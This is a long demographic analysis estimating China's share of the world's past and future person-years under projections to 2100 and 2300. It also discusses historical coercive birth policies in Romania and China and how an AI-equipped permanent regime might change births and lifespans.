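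If the shortfall of 0.9 million births continued every year from 2025 to 2100, about 68 million people would be missing at the end. On average they would have lived half of the 75 years, so the loss would be about

0.9 million × 75² / 2 = 2.5 billion person-years.

China's total would fall from 82 to 80 billion, and its share of the world total would fall from 11.2% to 10.9% if nothing else changed. Its share of the world's population in 2100 would fall from 6.3% to about 5.6%.

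Recent births suggest that the UN's medium scenario is somewhat too high for China, although one year of data is weak evidence for a 75-year trend and China's new subsidies could raise births. The effect on the regime's cumulative share is harder to judge, because births elsewhere may also be lower than the UN expects.

### Births in the rest of the world

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick estimate that the world's total fertility rate in 2026 is at most 2.19, compared with the UN's 2.23. That would put it just below the replacement level, which they estimate at about 2.20 rather than the usual 2.1. As Qazinform reports, they argue that the UN has not fully captured recent fertility declines in countries such as Egypt, Mexico and the Philippines.

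The difference in the current rate is small, and the economists accept that it is within measurement error. But if present trends continue, they expect the world's population to peak at about nine billion around 2056, almost three decades earlier than in the UN's medium scenario. This is close to the UN's low scenario, in which the population peaks at 8.95 billion in 2053 and, according to Wood Mackenzie, falls to 7.0 billion by 2100.

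If births were low everywhere, China's share of the world's cumulative person-years would probably rise. In the low scenario, the world's total would be about 622 billion, 15% below the medium scenario. China's birth rate for 2025 in the low scenario implies about 2.1 million fewer births a year than in the medium one. If that gap stayed the same until 2100, China's total would fall by only 7%, to about 76 billion, or 12.3% of the world's.

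This is because other countries' totals depend more on people not yet born. If the world had 132.5 million births a year until 2100, people born after 2024 could account for about half of its person-years. For China the figure is at most 31%. A general fall in fertility therefore reduces the rest of the world's total by a larger proportion than China's.

The UN has also been lowering its projections. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) reports that the 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing, while the 2022 edition projected a peak of about 10.4 billion in 2086 and the 2024 edition a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084. The 2024 edition lowered the projections for Asia, Africa and Latin America and raised those for Europe and North America.

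Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick start the comparison with the 2015 edition, which projected 11.21 billion people in 2100. Starting there makes the fall to 10.18 billion look especially steady, because the UN's 2013 projection was lower, at about 10.9 billion. But every revision since 2015 in these sources has been downward, which is some reason to expect the next edition to be lower too.

### Intervals and rival projections

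The UN Population Division's 95% interval for the world's population in 2100 is 9.0 to 11.4 billion. The interval for sub-Saharan Africa is proportionally much wider, at 2.7 to 4.5 billion around a central figure of 3.3 billion. The UN's summary report shows China's interval only as a shaded band on a chart, without numbers.

The UN expects the countries whose populations have already peaked to have 11 million births in 2054, with an interval from 8.2 to 14.6 million. China has 63% of the people in these countries, so the interval roughly indicates how uncertain the projection for China is. China's own interval is probably wider in proportion, because errors for different countries partly cancel out in a group.

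These intervals depend on the UN's model and the data it had at the time. A decade ago, the UN gave about a 30% chance that the world's population would stop growing this century. It now gives an 80% chance that the population will peak before 2100. A change that large suggests that the actual uncertainty is at least as wide as the intervals.

The US Census Bureau's population projections, released in December 2025, differ from the UN's mainly for the United States and Africa, according to Axios' *China on track for massive population decline*.

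| People in 2100 (millions) | UN medium scenario | US Census Bureau |
|---|---|---|
| China | 633 | 662 |
| India | about 1,500 | about 1,500 |
| United States | 421 | 370 |
| Democratic Republic of the Congo | 429 | 584 |

The Census Bureau's figure for China is 5% higher than the UN's, which would add about half a billion person-years if the difference built up after 2054. But the Bureau also projects that Africa's population will grow by 155% between 2030 and 2100, compared with about 120% in the UN's projection. If both projections start from a similar population in 2030, the Bureau's would give Africa over half a billion more people by 2100, and China's share of the world population would again be about 6%.

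The agreement on China is only limited evidence that the figures are accurate. The notice for the U.S. Census Bureau's release, *International Population Estimates and Projections* (2025), announced new data for only 21 countries, so other countries' figures may rest on older work. The Bureau and the UN also use many of the same censuses and birth records, so they could share the same errors.

The Census Bureau's lower figure matters more for the United States. If the population grows in a straight line from 344 million in 2024 to 370 million in 2100, the total is about 27 billion person-years, 8% below the UN's.

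Population forecasts can differ substantially depending on the method. In 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) in Seattle projected 8.8 billion people in 2100, with a 95% interval from 6.8 to 11.8 billion. It based future fertility on women's education and access to contraception, while the UN extends each country's past fertility. The Wittgenstein Centre in Vienna also models education, but its 2023 projection of 9.9 billion is close to the UN's, so modelling education does not by itself produce a low forecast.

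IHME's forecast for 2100 was about 2.1 billion below the UN's 2019 figure. Evidence since 2020 has led the UN to lower its projection, which has closed a third of that gap. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 yet, so IHME may still prove wrong.

The table below shows how several of these possibilities would change China's cumulative share. In the two rows that use the 95% interval, the world's population moves away from the medium scenario at a steady rate from 2024. This probably exaggerates the effect, because uncertainty about the next few decades is small.

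| Assumption for 2024–2100 | China's person-years (billions) | World's person-years (billions) | China's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN medium scenario | 82 | 734 | 11.2% |
| 0.9 million fewer births a year in China only | 80 | 731 | 10.9% |
| World reaches 11.4 billion in 2100, China unchanged | 82 | 780 | 10.6% |
| World falls to 9.0 billion in 2100, China unchanged | 82 | 689 | 12.0% |
| UN low scenario everywhere | 76 | 622 | 12.3% |

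All five shares are between 10% and 13%, so "about 11%" is a reasonable summary for China up to 2100. The share of people alive in 2100 is less certain because differences in births will have accumulated for 76 years by then.

The count for a fast-growing country is much less certain. The Democratic Republic of the Congo has 108 million people now, and most of the people a regime there would rule in 2100 have not been born. The Census Bureau's projection of the country's 2100 population is 36% above the UN's. The UN assumes that African fertility, now almost four children per woman according to Our World in Data, will fall below three by 2050 and approach two by the end of the century. A faster fall would reduce the number of people under an African regime and raise the shares of China, Russia and other countries where fertility is already low.

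## Person-years and births after 2100

China's share of the world's person-years up to 2100 is fairly certain, because most of those years will be lived by people who are already alive. By the early 22nd century, almost none of those people will be left. The size of every later generation depends on how many children are had by people who have not yet been born. In a count from 2024 to 2300, 200 of the 276 years fall after 2100.

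The UN's current projections stop at 2100, with fertility still below the replacement level. *Human Extinction* (2025) notes that the UN projects a world rate of 1.84 children per woman in that year. If the rate stayed there, the population would eventually fall to zero. Leaving aside digital people and the settlement of space, the number of people still to be born would then be finite and would depend strongly on the fertility rate.

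### Adding up all future generations

Suppose the last generation had *G* births and each later generation is *R* times the size of the one before, where *R* is the net reproduction rate. The next generation has *GR* births, the one after it *GR*², and so on. Call the sum of all these births *S*:

*S* = *GR* + *GR*² + *GR*³ + …

Multiplying both sides by *R* gives the same series without its first term:

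*RS* = *GR*² + *GR*³ + …

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves *S*(1 − *R*) = *GR*, so

*S* = *GR*/(1 − *R*).

This works only if *R* is below 1. At *R* = 1, every generation adds another *G* births, so the sum keeps growing for as long as births are counted. The table gives the total for several values of *R*. The fertility rates assume that almost all girls survive to have children, which puts the replacement level at about 2.05.

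| *R* | Total fertility rate | All future births | Part born in the next three generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.9*G* | 89% |
| 0.6 | 1.23 | 1.5*G* | 78% |
| 0.8 | 1.64 | 4*G* | 49% |
| 0.9 | 1.85 | 9*G* | 27% |
| 0.95 | 1.95 | 19*G* | 14% |
| 1 | 2.05 | no limit | – |

When fertility is low, even a large change in the rate has little effect on total future births. Raising it from 0.98 to 1.23 children per woman adds only about 0.6*G* births. Near replacement, a much smaller rise, from 1.85 to 1.95, adds 10*G*. The UN's world figure for 2100 is in this sensitive range, so small differences in assumed 22nd-century fertility lead to very large differences in estimates of how many people will ever live.

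The formula does not include the length of a generation. If women have their children at 35 instead of 25, the same births are spread over a longer time, so a count with a fixed horizon includes fewer of them.

### China's future births

China's fertility rate is about half the replacement level, according to Mint's *Why reversing China's demographic decline will prove far harder*. *R* also depends on the share of girls among newborns. The official health bulletin for 2025 gives 111.5 boys for every 100 girls, according to 第一财经's *中国人口出生率再次回落，新生男孩仍比女孩多* (2026), while the usual ratio is about 105. At one child per woman and the official ratio, a thousand women have about 473 daughters, of whom perhaps 468 reach childbearing age, so *R* is 0.47. With the usual ratio it would be 0.48, the value used here.

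China had 10.62 million births in 2021, 9.56 million in 2022, 9.02 million in 2023, 9.54 million in 2024 and 7.92 million in 2025, according to Global Times' *China records 7.92 million births in 2025 as birth rate declines* (2026). That is 46.7 million children in five years. At *R* = 0.48 they would have about 22 million children, 11 million grandchildren and 5 million great-grandchildren. Counting all later generations too, they would have 43 million descendants at *R* = 0.48 and 420 million at *R* = 0.9.

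For the whole country, the formula can start from the next generation instead of the last one. Since the next generation has *GR* births, the total is that number divided by 1 − *R*. If China has 7.92 million births a year for the next 30 years, the next generation will have 238 million births, and all future births will come to

238 million / (1 − 0.48) = 457 million.

The assumption of 7.92 million births a year is probably a little high. People aged 0 to 15 make up 16.4% of China's population, or 230 million, which is about 14.4 million for each year of age. At *R* = 0.48, they would have about 6.9 million children a year when they reach childbearing age. But births were unusually low in 2025, and starting from the 2021–2025 average would raise the total to about 540 million.

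China now has 1,405 million people, and at current fertility only 457 million more would ever be born there. Three quarters of the people a permanent regime would rule from now on are therefore already alive. At the official life expectancy of 79.25 years, the 457 million births would add about 36 billion person-years. People alive today account for at least 57 billion of the 82 billion person-years in the UN scenario to 2100. Adding the 36 billion to the 57 billion gives a little over 90 billion for all time, so a permanent Chinese regime would rule only slightly more person-years than one that lasted until 2100.

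The shortcut assumes that *R* stays constant forever, but no country's fertility has done so. It also ignores migration and assumes that longer lives, which would add person-years per birth, would not change the number of births. Its figures for late generations mean very little. After ten generations at *R* = 0.48, China would have about 5,000 births a year, and a society that small would be unlikely to keep the fertility habits of a country of 1.4 billion. These late generations add almost nothing to the sum when *R* is low. At *R* = 0.9, almost three quarters of the total comes after the first three generations, so the assumption of constant fertility matters much more.

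### The UN's 2004 projection to 2300

Demographers have made only a few detailed projections beyond 2100. The United Nations' *World Population to 2300* (2004) extended the UN's existing projection for each country past 2050, using three assumptions. Fertility in each country falls to 1.85 children per woman, but returns to replacement level after at most a century below it, and by 2175 at the latest. Life expectancy rises more and more slowly, reaching between 87 and 106 years by 2300. Nobody moves between countries after 2050.

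Under these rules the world's population peaks at 9.2 billion in 2075, falls to 8.4 billion in 2175 and recovers to 9.0 billion by 2300. China's population grows from 1,181.5 million in 2100 to 1,285.2 million in 2300 because fertility is back at replacement and people live longer. Chinese fertility fell below replacement in the early 1990s, so under the hundred-year rule it returns to replacement before 2100.

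The UN now expects China to have 633 million people in 2100, 46% fewer than it projected in 2004. The next table compares the older figures, from a UN list of the largest countries, with the current medium scenario.

| People in 2100 (millions) | 2004 projection | 2024 projection |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1,181 | 633 |
| India | 1,458 | about 1,500 |
| United States | 437 | 421 |
| World | about 9,100 | about 10,200 |

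The figures for India and the United States have held up well so far. The projected world total has risen by about 12%, mainly because the UN now expects far more people in Africa, whose projected share in 2100 has risen from 25% to 37%. China's has fallen from 13% to about 6%. Errors for different countries partly cancel in the world total, so a projection that is fairly accurate for the world can still be wrong by almost half for the number of people under one government.

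Shorter-term forecasts for China have missed by similar amounts. Mint reports that a projection from 2016, when China ended its one-child policy, put births in 2025 at 14.33 million. The actual number was 45% lower. An estimate based on the 2004 study would have given a regime roughly 250 billion person-years between 2100 and 2300, several times as many as the current UN figures for 2100 suggest.

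The study's range of scenarios did not protect its users from this error. *Dimensions of global population projections* notes that all of its long-term fertility assumptions were very close to replacement. The low scenario settled at 1.85 children per woman and gave 2.3 billion people in 2300, while the high scenario settled at 2.35 and gave 36.4 billion. The UN's current medium scenario puts world fertility at 1.84 in 2100, about the same as the low assumption in 2004. The UN itself called projections over such periods "little more than guesses" and presented them as a way to see where current trends would lead.

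### If fertility settles below replacement

The 2004 study assumed that fertility would return to replacement. Spears, Vyas and colleagues (2024), in *Long-term population projections*, projected the populations of 236 countries and areas by age and sex without that assumption. They followed the UN's 2022 zero-migration scenario until 2100. After that, each country's fertility moves by 3% every five years until it reaches a common long-run rate, and life expectancy rises everywhere to 100 years.

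The main example uses a long-run rate of 1.66 children per woman, the American rate in 2020. About 26 billion more people would be born. About 120 billion births have already happened, so roughly four fifths of all human lives would already have begun. At 1.2 children per woman, the rate in East Asia, the world would have fewer than a billion people after 2340, and its population would halve again in 40 years. Raising life expectancy to 120 years instead of 100 barely changes the speed of the decline, since most of the extra years come after people have had their children.

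The geometric series gives almost the same total. If the world has 132.5 million births a year until 2100, there will be about 10 billion births by then, 4 billion of them in the last 30 years. A fertility rate of 1.66 makes *R* about 0.81, so those 4 billion people would have about 17 billion descendants, bringing the total to 27 billion. The agreement suggests that the result of Spears and colleagues depends almost entirely on the assumed fertility rate and little on the details of their model.

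At its current fertility, China would have 457 million future births, equal to less than 2% of the 26 billion future births. But it accounts for about 11% of the world's person-years up to 2100. Most of the difference comes from the 1.4 billion people in China today, who will live many of those years but don't count as future births. The choice between births and person-years therefore matters more for China than for a country with a young population.

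Two of the same researchers, Geruso and Spears, use these projections in *With a Whimper* (2023) to question a common way of counting future people. Longtermism is the view that making the far future go well is an important moral priority, partly because so many people may live in it. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill illustrates the possible numbers with rows of stick figures, each standing for ten billion people. A population of ten billion that lasted 500 million years on Earth would need five million figures. Geruso and Spears reply that three figures would be enough at the American fertility rate.

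They acknowledge that they are answering a different question from MacAskill's. He estimates how many people could live if humanity avoided every obstacle, while they estimate how many would live if present birth rates lasted. Their conclusion hardly depends on the exact rate: 23% of all human lives would still be to come at 1.8 children per woman and 14% at 1.0. I calculate from their percentages that this is about 36 billion and 20 billion births. The difference is trivial beside MacAskill's five million stick figures, but the higher rate nearly doubles the denominator of a regime's share of future births.

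The argument rests on low fertility lasting for centuries. Spears and colleagues cite 27 countries in which women born since 1950 have averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. The average has not since returned to 2 in any of them. They also cite earlier work which found that the link between parents' and children's family size is too weak to raise overall fertility much, which counts against the idea that large families will pass on their habits and eventually dominate the population. But women born since 1950 represent only two or three generations, and the projections run for a dozen or more. Geruso and Spears call it silly to follow the curve all the way down. They claim that a few centuries of low fertility would be enough to make humanity much smaller, and therefore more vulnerable to other disasters.

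### When fertility recovers

A recovery in fertility would stop the population decline without reversing it. In a second set of projections, Spears and colleagues let world fertility start returning to replacement in a chosen year. The population settles at about 8 billion if the return begins in 2125, and at between 2 and 4 billion if it begins in 2175, after a period of very low fertility.

With fertility at 1.66 before the recovery, each year of delay makes the final population about 0.7% smaller. A 30-year delay makes it 19% smaller, which is one generation's decline at *R* = 0.81. By the same rule, waiting one more generation in a country with China's current fertility would cut the final population by about half.

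When China's fertility returns to replacement matters as much as whether it does. Assuming only that it will return "eventually" leaves open whether the regime would rule 400 million people in the long run or 100 million.

### A probability range for 2300

Neither of these studies attaches probabilities to its scenarios. *Probabilistic population forecasting* (Raftery and Ševčíková, 2023) does provide probabilities, by extending the UN's simulations of each country from 2100 to 2300.

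*The Social Cost of Carbon* (Rennert, Prest and colleagues, 2021), which uses the projections to estimate damage from climate change, describes how expert judgement changed them. Nine demographers reviewed the first results and thought the range for fertility was much too narrow. The lower end of the 95% interval for world fertility in 2300 was 1.66 children per woman, and many countries are already below that. The panel suggested 1.2, so the modellers added a random worldwide drift in fertility to allow for rates that low. They also treated migration as uncertain and limited population density.

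Nater's *Between 2 and 26 billion?* (2023) reports a median projection of 11.1 billion people in 2100, 10.4 billion in 2200 and 7.5 billion in 2300. For 2300, the 90% interval is 2.8 to 20.5 billion, and the 95% interval is 2.3 to 25.8 billion. Raftery and Ševčíková estimate a 90% chance that world fertility will be below replacement in 2300.

The bottom of the range depends partly on the model's assumption that world fertility will not fall below 1.2 children per woman or stay near that level for long. At 1.2, each generation would be about 40% smaller than the last, and Raftery and Ševčíková think it plausible that people would act before humanity came close to extinction. They may be right, but nobody has observed a society in that situation. The centre of the range now looks somewhat high, because the study used the UN's 2019 data, which projected that China's population would not peak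 for another decade.

The regime's share cannot be calculated from this wide range of world populations alone. If China had 400 million people in 2300, they would be 14% of a world population of 2.8 billion but only 2% of one of 20.5 billion. Low fertility tends to affect many countries at once, though, so if the world's population were very small, China's would probably be smaller too.

### Newer extrapolations

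Recent work mostly points to lower fertility but adds little reliable detail about the period after 2100. *The Great Filter hypothesis* (2026) extrapolates from a regression fitted to past fertility rates. In its projection, the world rate falls to 1.5 in 2100 and settles at about 1.35 in the 2200s. The population would drop to 2 billion by 2200, 1 billion by 2300 and 10 million by 2500.

Those milestones do not fit a steady fertility rate. At 1.35 children per woman, the population should fall by about three quarters in a century, but in this projection it only halves between 2200 and 2300 and then shrinks a hundredfold in the next 200 years. The projection also has the population peaking at 10.3 billion in 2084, as in the UN's medium scenario, even though it assumes much lower fertility. Its figure for 2200 is still plausible for the assumed rate. *Very long range global population scenarios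 to 2300*, by Basten, Lutz and Scherbov, had earlier projected 2.3 to 2.9 billion people in 2200 if world fertility settled at about 1.5.

Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's 2026 study, which projects that the world's population will peak in the 2050s, gives better evidence about where fertility is heading. Qazinform reports that it puts the 2025 rate at about 1.5 children per woman in Mexico, 1.35 in Iran, 1.0 in Colombia and below 0.9 in Thailand. Very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries, which makes it more likely that China's rate will become ordinary.

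### Three paths for the regime's share

A regime's share of the people alive after 2100 depends on its fertility relative to everyone else's. If all countries converge on the same rate, the share should stop changing. If the regime's rate stays lower, its share falls towards zero. If the regime alone returns to replacement fertility while the rest of the world shrinks, its share rises towards one.

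None of the long-range studies gives cumulative shares for a single government, so the figures below come from a simple calculation. It starts with the UN's medium scenario for 2100, which has 639 million people in China and 9,548 million elsewhere. As in the earlier example of a closed country, it divides each population into three 30-year age groups and assumes that everyone lives to 90.

The starting age groups are an assumption. If each Chinese generation before 2100 was a third smaller than the last (a fertility rate of about 1.4), China would have 134 million people under 30, 202 million aged 30 to 59 and 303 million aged 60 to 89. The three groups in the rest of the world are assumed to be equal in size. From 2100 the rest of the world has *R* = 0.9, close to the UN's projected world fertility for that year, and nobody migrates. China has *R* = 0.9 on the first path, two thirds on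 the second and 1 on the third.

| Path after 2100 | Cumulative share, 2024–2100 | Cumulative share, 2024–2200 | Cumulative share, 2024–2300 | Share of people alive in 2300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same fertility everywhere | 11.2% | 7.6% | 6.6% | 4.1% |
| China stays lower | 11.2% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 0.8% |
| Only China returns to replacement | 11.2% | 7.8% | 7.3% | 7.1% |

If fertility is the same everywhere, China's share of the people alive falls from 6.3% to about 4% and then stabilizes. The fall comes from population momentum. At the start of the 22nd century, China has far more old people than young people, and only 4% of the world's young people live there. As the older generations die, China's share of the total population falls to match its share of the young.

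Many forecasters assume some convergence of this kind. *Fertility, mortality, migration, and population scenarios for 195 countries and territories* describes the Wittgenstein Centre's assumption that low-fertility countries will move to 1.75 children per woman by 2200. Spears and colleagues also assume convergence, but they study the world total, for which differences between countries matter less. The assumption is convenient, but there is little evidence that countries will settle at exactly the same rate.

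Small lasting differences would be enough to change the outcome. On the second path, China has 168 million people in 2200 and 44 million in 2300. Its share of the people alive tends to zero, but its cumulative share of person-years, counted with no end date, would settle at about 3.4%. The rest of the world is shrinking too, so humanity's total person-years are finite, and those already lived under the regime remain a fixed part of them. China's cumulative share would tend to zero only if the rest of the world stopped shrinking.

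On the third path, China's population still falls to about 400 million by 2160 because of momentum, then holds steady while the rest of the world loses a tenth of its people each generation. China would not have half of humanity until about 3030, or about 2580 if fertility elsewhere settled at 1.66. A government that tried to follow this path by raising births would gain little in its first two centuries, and by the time it gained much, the assumption of steady fertility elsewhere would be hard to believe.

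China's share of the people alive in 2300 ranges from 0.8% to 7.1% across the three paths, but its cumulative share varies by less than two percentage points, because all three include the same 82 billion person-years before 2100 and the differences in population take generations to build up. Changing the rest of the world's fertility widens the range somewhat. China's cumulative share to 2300 would be 4.7% if other countries returned to replacement while China stayed lower, and 8.2% if they settled at 1.66 while China returned to replacement. A range of 5% to 8% is therefore reasonable for China up to 2300, if the UN's projections for 2100 are roughly right.

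All these shares assume that the regime survives. A regime entrenched in 2024 with a 1% chance of ending each year would have a 17% chance of lasting until 2200 and a 6% chance of lasting until 2300. Most of its expected person-years would come before 2100, and fertility in later centuries would hardly affect the count. If the yearly chance were 0.1%, the regime would have a 76% chance of reaching 2300, and later fertility would affect the count much more.

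An Indian regime would lose less of its share than a Chinese one. The UN expects 23.0 million births in India in 2026 and 8.6 million in China, according to Sözcü's *Doğum oranında Hindistan Çin'e fark attı*. India therefore has about 17% of the world's births, almost the same as its share of people, and population momentum will reduce its share much less than China's. If each Indian generation is 15% smaller than the last in the decades before 2100, and India then follows the same path as everyone else, its cumulative share would fall from 16.6% in 2100 to about 14% in 2300, more than twice China's share.

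Africa would gain the most people. In Raftery and Ševčíková's median projection, it has 3.9 billion in 2300, about half of the world total, so a large share of the people outside a Chinese or Indian regime would live there.

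## How the regime could change births and lifespans

The projections to 2100 and 2300 extend past trends in births and deaths, and none of them includes a government that takes lasting control of reproduction. Among governments that have tried, Romania's communist regime pushed births up until it fell in 1989, and China held them down for more than four decades before changing course. A regime that nobody can remove could keep such a policy for much longer.

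### Romania's abortion ban

In 1966 Nicolae Ceaușescu's government in Romania issued Decree 770, which outlawed most abortions and made modern contraceptives very hard to get. The total fertility rate nearly doubled within a year, from 1.9 to about 3.6 children per woman. As women found illegal abortions and contraceptives, the rate fell to 2.9 by 1970 and 2.2 by the early 1980s. It was about 2.3 in the regime's last years. Many women died from botched abortions.

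Part of the jump was a change in timing. A woman who has an unplanned child in 1968 may avoid a pregnancy a few years later and end up with the same number of children. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore compare Romania with Bulgaria, its communist neighbour, using completed fertility, the average number of children that women of the same generation have over their lives. Romanian women already had more children than Bulgarian women at the start of the data, and the gap did not keep widening under the decree. Marginal Revolution's *Can government coerce women into having more babies?* (2026) quotes this comparison at length.

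Stone (2026), in *Coercive Pronatalism Worked And Was Evil*, argues that the decree did raise fertility. Romania's yearly rate was higher than the average of several nearby countries for about 20 years, apart from a dip in the early 1980s. The women most exposed to the decree also had more children than women in any of those countries. Between 1966 and 1970 the rate of first births rose by only 4%, but third births rose by 165% and fourth births by 208%. Fifth births rose by 53%, even though the law still allowed women with four children to have abortions. Stone therefore partly credits the larger child benefits and tax breaks that came with the decree.

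Neither comparison is a strong test, since one relies on a single neighbour and the other on a simple average. But Stone points out that if the decree had lasted forever, the increase would have too, which matters for a permanent regime. Still, Romania's fertility rate in the late 1980s was only 0.4 above its level before the decree. Adding 0.4 to China's present rate of about 1.0 gives 1.4, which the UN already expects countries like China to reach by 2100 without coercion. The decree's effect may have been larger than 0.4, because fertility might have fallen without it, but Romania could not keep its rate near 3.6.

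### China's limits on births

China began to set compulsory limits on births around 1970. Its "Later, Longer, Fewer" campaign made couples marry later, wait longer between births and stop at two or three children. When the one-child policy followed in 1979–80, the fertility rate had fallen from about 6 births per woman to 2.75. *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (2015) calculates that as much as three quarters of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child policy, and rejects the official claim that the policy prevented 400 million births.

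Researchers also disagree about the earlier campaign. Kimberly Babiarz and colleagues compared provinces that started it at different times. They estimate that it cut fertility by almost one child per woman, less than a third of the decline before 1980, and prevented about 18 million births, according to *Can fertility return to replacement levels?* (2026).

Gietel-Basten, Han and Cheng (2019), in *Assessing the impact of the "one-child policy" in China*, compared China's fertility with that of a "synthetic China", a weighted average of countries that resembled China before each policy began. They conclude that the 1970s campaign left China with about 85 million fewer people by the end of that decade, and that the one-child policy had no statistically significant effect.

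Goodkind (2019), in *Formal comment on “Assessing the impact of the ‘one-child policy’ in China”*, puts the combined effect of all the limits at well over half a billion people. South Korea makes up three quarters of the synthetic China for the one-child period, and Goodkind objects that South Korea's economy was at least two decades ahead of China's. Goodkind argues that without the one-child policy, fertility would have rebounded to about four children per woman as couples caught up on births that the earlier campaign had delayed. This is the weakest part of the argument, because few countries have had a rebound of that size. But it is hard to believe that the policy did nothing, given that doctors sterilised nearly one in four Chinese women in the early 1980s.

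The dispute makes a large difference to the count. With half a billion more people, China would now have almost 22% of the world's population instead of 17%. If Gietel-Basten and colleagues are right, its share would still be about 17%.

Births did not recover after China lifted its limits. Wang, Mo and Kuang (2025), in *Effect evaluation, prediction and response strategy analysis of China’s birth policy adjustment*, find no significant increase in births after the country allowed all couples two children in 2016. Their test is indirect, because the change applied everywhere at once and they could only compare more urban provinces with less urban ones, but the result fits the national figures. It is much easier for a government to stop couples from having children they want than to make them want more.

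### China's incentives since 2025

China's government now wants more births. In 2025 it introduced a subsidy of 3,600 yuan (about $530) a year for each child under three and began to waive fees for the last year of kindergarten. More than 25 million children had received the 2026 subsidy by August (Xinhua, *China fosters birth-friendly environment with better services*, 2026). The government's five-year plan aims to stabilise the number of newborns, and the subsidy will cost about 110 billion yuan in 2026 (Xinhua, *China distributes childcare subsidies to over 25 million babies in 2026*, 2026). Reuters estimates the cost at 180 billion yuan when insurance payments for pregnancy and childbirth are included (Master, *China revs up fiscal support to boost births*, 2026).

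Some of China's measures to raise births are less friendly. Since 1 January 2026 it has charged a 13% tax on condoms and contraceptive drugs. Local officials have also tracked women's menstrual cycles and issued guidelines to reduce abortions without a medical reason, according to Telegraph India's *China birthrate hits record low again despite aggressive push to boost fertility* (2026).

The 17% fall in births in 2025 is weak evidence about the subsidy's effect, because parents had conceived most of that year's babies before it existed. AP's *China’s population falls again as births drop to lowest rate* (2026) adds that 2025 was a Year of the Snake, which many Chinese parents consider a poor year for having a child.

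There is no official figure for births in 2026 yet. Yi Fuxian, who studies China's population, expects more than 8 million this year but only a little over 7 million in 2027, according to Easy Mandarin News' *Fewer People Are Getting Married in China* (2026). Yi bases the 2027 forecast on marriages, which he considers a good guide to the next year's births. Marriages in the first nine months of 2026 were the lowest for 18 years, according to Reuters' *China’s marriage rate in third quarter tumbles to 18-year low* (2026). The decline is getting faster, and Yicai Global's *New Marriages in China Sink to 18-Year Low in First Nine Months* (2026) gives falls of 6%, 9% and 15% in the first three quarters.

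The number of potential mothers is shrinking too. Liang (2026), in *中国如何维持800万的出生人口？*, calculates that China will have 152 million women aged 20 to 39 in 2030, down from 173 million in 2025. Fertility would have to rise above 1.1 children per woman to keep births at 8 million a year. Liang fears that it will instead drop to about 0.78 by 2030, following South Korea's path, which would mean roughly 5.5 million births. Liang proposes paying 200,000 yuan per child, almost 19 times what the national subsidy pays over three years.

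Larger payments have worked to some extent elsewhere. *Could a child subsidy increase long-run fertility and stability of families?* (Sorvachev and Yakovlev, 2020) estimates that Russia's "Maternity Capital" grants raised fertility by 10% in the short run and more than 20% in the long run. *Can Maternity Benefits Have Long-Term Effects on Childbearing?* (Malkova) finds that Soviet benefits introduced in 1981 raised fertility by 8.2% within a year and that women had more children as a result. These studies are good evidence that money can do more than change the timing of births. But a 20% increase would raise China's fertility only from about 1.0 to 1.2 children per woman.

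### What a more capable state might do

*Can fertility return to replacement levels?* quotes Geruso and Spears as saying that no policy has ever raised low fertility back to replacement level and kept it there. That record is strong evidence about governments with ordinary powers. A permanent regime with advanced AI would have powers that no past government had, so any claim about what it could achieve is speculative.

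Closer surveillance is the least speculative possibility. Goodkind notes that China enforced its birth limits well in the 1970s partly because officials could easily watch for pregnancies on collective farms, and that enforcement weakened when the farms broke up. AI could restore that oversight and extend it to cities. It would make a ban on abortion harder to evade than Romania's was, so births might not fall back as far after the first jump. But preventing abortions adds births only if people conceive, and many of China's missing births are due to people marrying late or not at all. A state that wanted those births would have to force people to conceive.

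The state could also raise the children itself. According to AP, most Chinese families that have few children cite the cost and pressure of bringing them up, and state child-rearing would remove both. Romania's government encouraged parents to hand children over to state orphanages, which it believed would produce ideal communist citizens, and Stone counts the results among the decree's worst effects. AI tutors and robot carers might make such homes cheaper to run, but nobody knows whether the homes would be good places to grow up, or whether parents would have more children if the state raised them.

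Artificial wombs would remove the need for willing mothers. Geruso and Spears mention "artificial robotic wombs and synthetic nannies" as something an optimist might hope for, but doubt that anyone should be confident of having them within 300 years. A regime with very advanced AI might develop them much sooner, but it would need millions of them. To keep 1.4 billion people at a life expectancy of 80, China needs 17.5 million births a year, 9.6 million more than it had in 2025. If each artificial pregnancy took nine months, about 7.2 million wombs would have to run continuously to make up the difference. After 18 years, the state would be raising over 170 million children born this way.

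### Whether the regime would want more people

China now wants more births mainly for economic reasons. It has 323 million people over 60, and the number of workers who support them is falling. If AI did the work of workers and soldiers, much of that motive would disappear.

The regime might then lose interest in births and stop paying parents. This would hardly change the count, because the payments have had little visible effect so far. It might also come to see ordinary people as an expense and a possible source of revolt, and limit births again. China's government has already restricted births for decades because it thought a smaller population suited its plans. A regime with no use for its people could also spend less on their health, which would shorten their lives.

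There are also reasons to expect the opposite. Ceaușescu wanted more Romanians partly for the greatness of the country, and a ruler with robot soldiers could still want that. AI could also make it easier for the state to afford more children. Liang's proposal would cost about 2 trillion yuan a year, which is a huge sum for China today but perhaps a small one for an economy that AI had made much larger. Which motive would be stronger is hard to say and could vary from ruler to ruler.

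### Longer lives

The 7.92 million children born in China in 2025 will live about 634 million person-years if they live to 80 on average. If they live to 120 on average, the total will be about 950 million, or 50% more.

People already alive would gain too. Forty extra years for each of China's 1,405 million people would add 56 billion person-years, more than the 36 billion that all future births would add at current fertility. This assumes a treatment arrives immediately and works even for the very old.

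A later date gives a more cautious figure. The UN's medium scenario implies roughly 1.25 billion deaths in China between 2024 and 2100, or 16.5 million a year. Suppose that from 2050 a treatment delays every death by 40 years. Those who would have died in the 2050s gain the full 40 years before 2100, and those who would have died between 2060 and 2100 gain 20 on average:

16.5 million × (10 × 40 + 40 × 20) = 19.8 billion person-years.

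With the treatment, China's total to 2100 would rise from 82 to 102 billion person-years, and its population in 2100 would double to about 1.3 billion. Its share of the world's person-years would rise from 11.2% to 13.6% if no other country had the treatment, and to about 12% if every country got it in 2050. The share would rise even in the second case because China's people are older and more of them would otherwise die before 2100.

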